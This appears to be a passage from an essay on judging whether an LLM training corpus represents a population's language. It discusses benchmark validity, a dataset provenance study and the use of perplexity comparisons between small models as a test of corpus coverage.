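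Stoltz and colleagues warn that a measure stops being good once people aim for it, and that developers can choose tests and competing models that favor their own. They also raise construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it does. A school science test may validly measure what a model knows about science, but it was not designed to measure whose English is in the training data.

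*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) recorded the languages and the makers' countries for nearly 4,000 public datasets. Organisations in North America and Europe had produced 93 percent of the text. The number of languages had grown to more than 600, but the balance between them had not improved significantly since 2013. Developers use the text datasets in this study to refine a model after its main training, so these figures don't describe Common Crawl or the Common Pile. The same method would work for those two, but it wouldn't show what kinds of people wrote the English text, such as judges or home inspectors.

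Perplexity comes closer to what a linguist needs. If P is the language of the target population and Q is the model's predictions, then

log(perplexity) = H(P) + D(P, Q).

H(P) is the unpredictability of the language, which is the same for every model. D(P, Q) measures how far the model's predictions are from the population's usage, and it is zero only if they match exactly. So a low perplexity on a representative sample is good evidence that the training corpus has prepared a model for that population's language. Models also differ in how well they learn, so the comparison has to use identical ones.

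The representative sample is hard to obtain, and a compiler who already had a large one wouldn't need a whitelist. But a test sample can be far smaller than a training corpus. A compiler could collect a few hundred texts from each register, written either before 2022 or under observation, then train two small models the size of those Kandpal and colleagues used, one on the whitelist and one on the crawl. Comparing the models' perplexity on each register would show which kinds of writing the whitelist covers badly. The test texts must not appear in either training corpus or contain AI text, because AI text would favour the model trained on the more contaminated corpus.
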